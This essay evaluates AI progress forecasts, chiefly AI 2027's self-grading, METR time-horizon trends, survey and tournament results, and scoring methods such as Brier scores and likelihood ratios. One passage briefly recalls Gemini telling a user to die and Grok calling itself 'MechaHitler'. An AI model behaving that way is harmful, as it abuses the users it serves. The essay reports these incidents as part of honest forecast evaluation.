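The grade for a valuation forecast can also depend on which price the grader uses. AI 2027 has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A few months after the February grading, Lifland said that valuations were about on trend. A reader who used only official figures had OpenAI at $852 billion, but Lifland put more trust in private trading of the companies' shares, where OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $1 trillion. A rule written in advance could have settled which price to use.

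The grade for research speed is much harder to interpret. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. After publication, METR reported a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

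Some invented numbers show why this produces such a low grade. Suppose a scenario has AI's speed-up growing from 20% to 50% in nine months, and the grader later concludes that it grew from 0% to 25% in that time. The speed-up grew by only 5 of the expected 30 percentage points when measured from the scenario's starting point, a pace of 0.17, but by 25 of the 30 when measured from the corrected one, a pace of 0.83.

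Kokotajlo says the 17% is harsh because the speed-up has grown about as fast as expected, from a lower start. (Lifland described the result in the same thread as progress being 17% slower than predicted, but this was probably a slip, since it would mean a multiplier of 0.83, which doesn't fit the February post.) Kokotajlo's defence is reasonable for the rate of growth. But AI 2027 still overstated how much AI was already helping researchers, and the scenario's later events depend on how large that help is.

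Nobody can measure the speed-up well enough to settle this. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was weighing two conflicting estimates. A newer METR study found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's staff, in a survey, estimated a factor of four. METR suspects its figure is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff's estimate is probably too high. Both studies concern coding, and the effect on research as a whole is smaller because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

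The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is compared with METR's data. The pace is 0.66 against the faulty graph published with the scenario, which showed horizons rising faster than they did. It is 1.04 against a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, which they chose from the runs where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model, whose code was public from the start. But 0.66 better describes the forecast people received, because most readers had seen only the graph, and the authors picked out the 1.04 run after the results were in.

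The same problem will arise at the end of 2026. The typical run from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. A path that the authors drew by hand with their newer model, also meant to match AI 2027's speed, reaches about a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours. The second target is about 17 times the first, so a system that easily passed the first could still fall far short of the second.

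### The later grades

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August it revised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had published no newer grading by early October.

Part of the increase could come from a change in which predictions were counted. The August average leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench claim with its pace of 0.2. It also leaves out the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well, so the net effect isn't obvious. Dropping old claims makes sense for measuring how far AI has come by now. But the two averages then cover different claims, so the increase alone can't show that AI sped up between February and August.

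They also gave up on grading the leading Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data, and began to estimate separately how much publicly available and internal AI systems speed up research. The worst result in August was for public attention to AI, because the survey they used showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but replacing measures only after they give bad results will bias the average grade upward.

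AI 2027 was unusual in predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow, including his own. The main exception was company leaders, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months, or between 0.33 and 1 times the predicted pace.

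### Who grades, and how hard were the claims?

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and published their calculations in a spreadsheet. Outsiders can check their figures for revenue and benchmark scores, but the grades for research speed and the largest training run depend on the authors' own estimates.

Outside coverage hasn't yet produced a second measurement, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) repeats the authors' figure of roughly two thirds. The article adds some evidence about AI agents, which the scenario expected to struggle with the general public while they began to transform coding and research. Few people used the web browsers with built-in agents that OpenAI and Perplexity launched, and a shopping feature that OpenAI tried with Walmart had disappointing results, while coding agents advanced very quickly over the same period.

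Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these were easy to get right. For example, the scenario has a company write a document of goals and rules and train its model to follow it. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that companies already did this when the scenario came out. Describing the present correctly shows that a writer is well informed, but it isn't evidence that they can predict. A fair scorecard would either leave such claims out or record how likely an informed reader would have thought each one in April 2025.

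Other verdicts depend on reading the scenario generously. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's February blog post noted that the project's own graph seemed to give Agent-1, the fictional model of late 2025, an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No real system was close to that, so the commenter asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. One answer is that the scenario's prose describes Agent-1 loosely enough to fit a much weaker system, which makes the prose a poor test of how capable AI has become.

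Another reader objected to the verdict on biological weapons. AI 2027 says that a model from late 2025 could substantially help terrorists design such weapons, and its authors called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into higher risk categories. The reader replied that both companies had acted as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The companies' decisions are evidence that the risk had become hard to dismiss, which is a weaker claim than the scenario's.

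The authors left open whether they had been right to predict that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but users had provoked only some of Grok's behaviour. A reader also pointed out that companies now seem to release their best coding systems within a month or two, whereas the reader had understood the scenario to mean that OpenBrain would keep Agent-1 to itself for much longer. The authors agreed with this point, which they had forgotten to mention.

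### Late or wrong?

A pace multiplier treats every shortfall as a delay. This works for quantities that will almost certainly keep rising, such as a benchmark score, but a predicted event that hasn't happened may never happen.

The scenario's account of China is the best example so far. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership commits itself fully to AI in mid-2026, begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to a single huge site. In August the authors called this part "more of a miss". They thought they would probably have heard by then if it had happened, but admitted that they aren't experts on China.

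The prediction that China would nationalise its AI research could just be late. It was due 1.25 years after the scenario began. If progress is running at 75% of the scenario's speed, it would be due after 1.67 years, around the end of 2026, and at 65% speed, in about March 2027. If China hasn't nationalised its AI research by then, slower progress can't explain the miss. Scenario writers could set a deadline like this for each event at publication, and graders would have to count the prediction as wrong if the event hadn't happened by that date.

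AI 2027 also differs from events in ways unrelated to timing, such as the structure of the industry. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at no more than two months, and that lead won't necessarily grow with time. A reader doubted that any single company leads at all, since each is ahead in different areas. The mistake matters to the plot because a company with rivals two months behind has much less room to slow down than OpenBrain has.

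The scenario's predictions about China's position in AI have held up better than its predictions about Chinese policy. It put the best Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, and in August the authors estimated that the actual gap was about seven months. They also thought 12% was still a reasonable guess at China's share of the world's AI computing power.

The spread of the multipliers is another test. If the world were following AI 2027 at a slower pace, different measures would show similar delays. But revenue ran slightly ahead while SWE-bench scores rose at a fifth of the expected speed, which doesn't look like a uniform delay. Kokotajlo's method includes checking whether events are "roughly on track" or heading somewhere else entirely before calculating a pace, but it has no rule for deciding which is the case. One possible rule is to stop using a single pace when the fastest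 category is moving more than, say, three times as fast as the slowest. AI 2027 would exceed that limit because of research speed, although Kokotajlo could fairly answer that this category reflects a wrong starting value.

### From a pace to a new date

Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust his forecasts. If an event comes at time T in the scenario, which starts in April 2025 (2025.25 as a decimal), and the pace is m, the new date is

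2025.25 + (T − 2025.25)/m

In August the authors dated the scenario's full automation of coding to the start of 2027, so at a pace of 0.75 it would happen at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75, or mid-2027. The table gives dates for other paces using the same formula, with January 2028 as the scenario's date for superintelligence.

| Pace | Source | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The scenario itself | January 2027 | January 2028 |
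| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | Kokotajlo's figure in August | mid-2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest February average | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 0.17 | Research speed alone | mid-2035 | mid-2041 |

The last row is there because Second Thoughts considers AI's speed-up of its own development the most important part of the forecast. If only that mattered, and its true rate were 0.17, the scenario would be many years off. Kokotajlo's explanation of the low grade is a good reason not to take the row literally, but the row shows how much the result depends on using the average instead of the category most central to the scenario.

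Small changes in the choice of milestone also shift the projected date. The scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, arrives in March 2027. For that milestone, a pace of 0.75 gives November 2027 instead of mid-2027.

The formula assumes that a delay grows in proportion to elapsed time. After nine months at 65% speed, the world has covered just under six months of the scenario, so it is about three months behind. AI would automate coding in about April 2027 if the delay stays at three months, or in December 2027 if it keeps growing at the same rate. The 2025 results don't show whether the delay is fixed or growing. We would expect a fixed delay if the scenario had the right growth rates but the wrong starting point, which is how Kokotajlo describes the error in research speed.

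The delay could also grow faster than the formula allows. In February the authors expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Including this slowdown moved their range for the takeoff from late 2027 – mid-2029 to mid-2028 – mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo compared the unadjusted date of mid-2027 with the results of three other methods and was encouraged that they roughly agreed. A similar adjustment would have made his date later and the agreement weaker. The methods also share his guesses about the inputs, although he says he made those before calculating the results.

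The pace of progress measured in 2025 is a test of the scenario's early predictions, but it is very little evidence about the speed of the takeoff in the second half. The AI Futures Project explained in the scenario that its predictions for 2025 and 2026 came largely from extending straight trend lines, and that the forecast becomes much less certain in 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development substantially.

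One commenter at Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of an abrupt jump after that, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. The blog's writer thought that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something messier mostly agree about what comes before very powerful AI. Lifland objected that evidence to distinguish the two views will appear before then, though it will need careful interpretation. In February he and Kokotajlo wrote that even the end of 2026 would probably be too early to know with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

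The pace has had little influence on Kokotajlo's forecasts. In February his median for full automation of coding was 2029, later than the mid-2028 date that the adjusted pace implied. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he used the 75% figure to move his forecast one month earlier. Giving the method this little weight seems about right, because it can go wrong in so many ways.

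### Two earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* says the scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted that language models would improve by reasoning step by step and by using more computation when answering. The scenario also predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

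Both verdicts come from people who worked on AI 2027, and both emphasise the successes. Kokotajlo has acknowledged at least one miss: AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. A proper assessment of the 2021 scenario would grade all its claims, including the forgotten ones. Still, its predictions about reasoning and export controls are impressive, because they were specific and few people were making them in 2021. They are better evidence of skill than most of AI 2027's qualitative successes, which were about events only months away.

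Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, mainly by extending trends in effective compute. He expected training computation and better algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold increase. The Epoch AI figures that Alexander cites give a yearly increase of 10.7 times. Nathan Delisle, who audited the essay's numbers in June 2025, also found the predicted pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line. Investment in data centres has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected.

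*Situational Awareness* has done worse on revenue. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but the most generous count in Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation was about $60 billion. The same revenue growth counts as a success for AI 2027, which set a different target. Harris also found that AI had reached the benchmark scores Aschenbrenner predicted without the shocking jump in ability he described.

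Graders disagree about Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source AI would fade as American companies guarded their methods. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, and a gap of about seven months to the American leaders is hard to describe as fading. On a narrower reading, he meant only that the very best systems would stay proprietary, which they have. The broader reading fits his argument better, because he wanted the US government to treat the companies' secrets as a lasting national advantage. If rivals can catch up within months, guarding those secrets delays them only briefly.

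His most important predictions, the ones that made the essay famous, are still open. He expected AI to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and the US government to start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As with AI 2027, the predictions that can already be checked are mostly extensions of existing trends.

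## Comparing a model with simpler forecasts

A prediction that extends an existing trend shows forecasting skill only if it is more accurate than a straight line drawn on a chart. Many published track records leave this comparison out. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate is excellent if informed readers would have given each event a 20% chance beforehand, but poor if they would have given it 80%. The editors recognise the problem and note that predicting nothing unusual would score well without informing readers.

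### Brier scores and skill scores

The Brier score is the usual measure of error for probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the error on that question is (p − o)². The Brier score is the average error over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues, also add the error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version, the Brier Index, in which higher scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

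A skill score compares the model's Brier score with a baseline's:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 means the model's forecasts were perfect, 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse. Here are five invented forecasts.

| Event | Model | Baseline | Happened? | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
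| AI sets a record on a coding test | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A government nationalises an AI company | 40% | 5% | No | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Spies steal a leading AI model | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |

On the first four events, the model and the baseline both gave more than 50% to everything that happened and less than 50% to everything that didn't, so both have a hit rate of 100%. But the model's Brier score is 0.075, worse than the baseline's 0.0638, which gives the model a skill of about −0.18. It scored worse because it gave nationalisation and theft too high a probability. Adding the fifth event raises the Brier scores to 0.092 for the model and 0.179 for the baseline, and the model's skill to 0.49. One surprise reversed the result, so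 a skill score based on a handful of questions is very unreliable.

The choice of questions can matter as much as their number. Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts, reports that its AI predictions clearly beat naive baselines. It was responding to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance, and it says that claim depends on a small subset of the questions or on a doubtful assumption. Metaculus was judging its own record, but anyone can repeat this kind of check if the questions are public.

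For quantities such as revenue, *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) recommends the relative absolute error, which is the forecast's absolute error divided by that of a forecast of no change. A value below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. That assumption is easy to beat when a quantity is growing quickly, and a forecast that the trend will continue is usually harder to beat.

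### The trend in time horizons

Simple trend extrapolation is a serious alternative to a detailed model. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also points out that progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

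METR's time horizons allow a simple test of trend extrapolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. Extrapolating with METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or about 3.2 hours. The measured time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a slightly shorter long-run doubling time of 196 days, which only raises the prediction to 3.4 hours.

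The two measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because METR fixed a statistical mistake after the 60-minute estimate and before the 12-hour one. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Correcting the 60-minute estimate too could only lower the starting point, so the trend's forecast would miss by a little more.

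A forecaster could have done much better with a different trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but that this estimate rested on only six data points. Over 346 days, a five-month doubling time gives about five hours and a three-month one gives about 14, and the actual result falls within that range. In early 2025, it was far from obvious that six points should outweigh a six-year record. Even the simplest baseline therefore requires a judgement about which stretch of data to extend, and someone who chooses the stretch after seeing the result can make the baseline look very accurate or very inaccurate.

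Cotra faced the same choice a year later. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of 2026. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she had gone slightly higher in case the recent pace was faster. Two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, when the long-run trend would have given about six. Her upward adjustment was evidently too small, although she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks.

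### A survey of 421 forecasters

In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest, a website and newsletter, asked its readers to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed all 421 responses in a post written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents weren't typical of the public. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many therefore shared AI 2027's general outlook, but they didn't have to build a model to take part.

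The table gives their median forecasts. The last column is the relative absolute error, calculated from the other figures.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
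| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The forecasters did very well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench, where their forecasts were barely more accurate than assuming no change. But that comparison depends on the starting score. Early respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the best score was 55%. Measured from that score, the relative error is only 0.27.

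They did worst on public concern, where assuming no change would have been almost eight times as accurate. Some who gave very high figures had expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm the public within the year.

Revenue was the biggest surprise in the other direction. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even a forecaster who started from the right figure and sensibly expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, which was far too low.

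Cotra, who came third in the survey, made much the same mistakes. She overestimated scores on almost every benchmark and underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She said people are usually accused of the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts therefore have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With three questions this could easily be bad luck, but it shows how much a single confident miss costs. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.)

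Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These figures are less informative than they look because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. For example, one unexpected year for AI companies' sales made dozens of people wrong at once.

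People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. As Epoch AI points out, the two views might not lead to different benchmark forecasts, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores mean such machines are close. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for either view.

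### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The more formal Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have been settled. Four of these concerned AI test scores and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

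| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little from AI, and the superforecasters were further off. But both were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

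Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both algorithms predict these well. So the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad better than people did.

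The tournament's organisers also found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of existential risk. A good short-term record may therefore be little help in judging long-term claims.

The same institute now runs a regular panel on AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The great majority of their forecasts predict far less than the leaders of AI companies say is coming. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median doesn't show how widely opinion ranges.

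Late in 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but expecting about two solved problems when the result was five is a smaller error than the five-year gap suggests.

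In another survey, from April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, while the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Extending that record at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 3.5 hours by 31 December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The medians could still prove right, but only if the record hardly rises for the rest of the year.

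### Are simple methods more accurate?

Green and Armstrong's review is the strongest general evidence against elaborate forecasting models. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

Much of the evidence comes from competitions that test many forecasting methods on the same data. One competition used 1,001 series, mostly of economic and business figures, with forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Two very simple methods had errors 34% smaller than the complex ones. In a later competition the advantage was only about 1%. Green and Armstrong think the advantage shrank because entrants had learned to build the simple methods into their own.

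Green and Armstrong admit that their overall estimate is crude and that their search wasn't comprehensive. They also decided for themselves which methods counted as complex, and the researchers behind one of the papers disagreed with their reading of it. Green and Armstrong strongly advocate simplicity, but they say they asked repeatedly for evidence against their view and received very little.

They call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it and explain how it works, however many variables it has. Breaking a problem into parts counts as simple, although they warn that multiplying the parts together can multiply the errors. Cotra's basic calculation might meet this definition. The AI 2027 timelines model probably doesn't, because titotal had to derive its central equation from a verbal description. That would put the model in the group with the worse record,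 though it isn't necessarily wrong.

Green and Armstrong also explain why people might trust such models too much. In one experiment they cite, 200 readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research summary more highly when it included an irrelevant sentence containing an equation.

The review's evidence on role-playing also applies to the political half of AI 2027. Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 novices to predict decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about each side's role and aims. Both groups did little better than the 28% expected from guessing. When other people acted out the roles and negotiated with each other, the errors fell by 41%. A writer who imagines what Washington and Beijing will do is using a method close to the one that failed. A scenario's author could run such role-plays and publish how often each decision came up, which would give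 readers a baseline for the plot.

It is less clear how far the review applies to AI progress. Many of the series it covers go up and down or grow slowly, so assuming no change works well. One simple method it praises is to "damp" a trend, which means assuming that growth will gradually slow when the future is uncertain. For time horizons in 2025, damping would have lowered a forecast that was already too low. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, accepts the related advice that forecasters should be conservative in average situations, but argues that no single method of extrapolation suits every problem.

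Defenders of detailed models can also argue that extrapolating a trend cannot predict when the trend will break. The claim that AI will start to automate AI research implies that growth will change, and extrapolating from past data can neither confirm nor refute it. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues make a related recommendation for monitoring systems that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends.

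A causal argument can just as easily predict a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which an AI improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Companies were rapidly increasing the share of their computing power devoted to it. That share can't keep growing quickly once it is large, so the essay predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. AI 2027 predicts the opposite for 2027. Both arguments go beyond extending the trend, and at most one can be right, so being able to predict a break helps only if the forecaster predicts the correct one.

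### Fair comparisons with AI 2027

A fair comparison needs forecasts that answer the same question, have the same deadline and were made at about the same time. Few of AI 2027's claims can be compared this way, because hardly anyone asked other forecasters the same questions in April 2025.

The AI Digest survey is the closest comparison for benchmarks and revenue, although its respondents answered a few months earlier and so knew less. Both the survey and the scenario were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario's forecast of 85% for mid-2025 has a relative absolute error of 4.2, far worse than assuming no change. The scenario did much better than the survey on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for its leading company alone, while the survey's median for three companies combined was $16 billion.

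The OSWorld benchmark shows how easily such comparisons can change. AI 2027's forecasts for mid-2025 and early 2026 imply a score of about 78% at the end of 2025, while the survey's median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the actual score as 66.3%, which was closer to the survey's forecast. It later revised the score to 72.6%, making AI 2027 more accurate. The benchmark's developers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so neither forecast was for exactly the test that produced these scores.

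Time horizons allow a better comparison because METR's trend and the AI 2027 timelines model can both start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025. The table uses the model's central inputs and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Forecast from April 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's superexponential curve | 2.2 hours | 2.5 hours | October 2026 |
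| AI 2027's exponential curve | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours | February 2027 |
| METR's 207-day trend | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours | Early 2028 |
| Record reported by METR | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours | |

When errors are measured as ratios, both of the model's curves were closer to the record than the long-run trend was on both dates. When they are measured in hours, the superexponential curve missed by slightly more than the trend in April. The exponential curve was closest in April and the superexponential one in May, after a single new system had doubled the record. The data therefore don't yet favour the model's most distinctive assumption, that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Most of the model's advantage comes from its starting doubling time of 4.5 months, which is within the range METR had already mentioned for 2024. Extending that recent trend would have done about as well.

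The AI Futures Project's February grading put progress at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. By the same kind of calculation, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, 50% time horizons grew 2.1 times as fast as METR's long-run trend, doubling 3.6 times instead of 1.7. On this measure, AI 2027 was too fast, but its error was smaller than that of the cautious baseline, which was too slow.

The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 can also be tested against the AI 2027 model. The panel's median expert expects an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, while a typical model run, among those that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027, reaches about 120 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 20 hours, so a result below that would favour the experts, provided METR can still measure horizons that long. The experts have an unfair advantage because they answered a year later than the modellers.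 For eight-hour tasks, the panel's median superforecaster expects an 80% success rate in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

None of these surveys included AI 2027's version of the events that matter most to its plot, such as the theft of a leading model or a race between governments that cut corners on safety. Even if some of them happen, nobody will be able to calculate how much better AI 2027's forecasts were than those of other informed people. Organisers could still fix this for the events due in 2027 by asking a panel for probabilities before the year begins.

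## Testing theories that give few dates or numbers

Many of the arguments behind detailed models of AI give no dates. Someone may argue that AI will start to improve itself suddenly, or that capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended, without saying when. A reader can still test such a theory by comparing how probable it and its rivals made something we have since observed.

### Likelihood ratios

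The likelihood ratio compares two theories on one observation:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if theory A is true / probability of the observation if theory B is true

Multiplying the old odds between the theories by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose A and B are the only theories being considered, and an event happened to which A gave a 60% chance and B gave 20%, so the ratio is 3. A reader who thought the two theories equally likely should now favour A by three to one, which is 75%. A reader who started at 10% for A, or odds of one to nine, should move to three to nine, or 25%.

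If an event was 90% likely under both theory A and theory B, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the event doesn't change the odds between them. This is true however dramatic the event is and however clearly A's supporters predicted it. They can claim credit only over people who thought the event was less likely.

If an event would support a theory, its absence has to count against that theory. In the first example, the chance of no event was 40% under A and 80% under B, so that result would have favoured B by two to one. Supporters who would have counted either result as a success haven't worked out what their theory predicts.

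Theories stated in words don't come with these probabilities, so people have to supply them. Before looking at the result, a reader can write down which outcomes the theory makes likely or unlikely and what rival theories predict. Rough estimates such as "about twice as likely" are enough. It helps if each theory's supporters provide its numbers, because opponents tend to choose the version that is easiest to refute.

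### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, during a long argument about how AI would develop, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's was under 8% and Yudkowsky's was over 16%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). OpenAI announced a gold-level result in July 2025, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the bet's outcome.

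The result favours Yudkowsky's figure by at least two to one (16/8). Christiano described this as one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's figure by about 1.1 to one (92/84), or roughly an eighth of a bit. He would have needed seven or eight wins of that size to make up for this loss.

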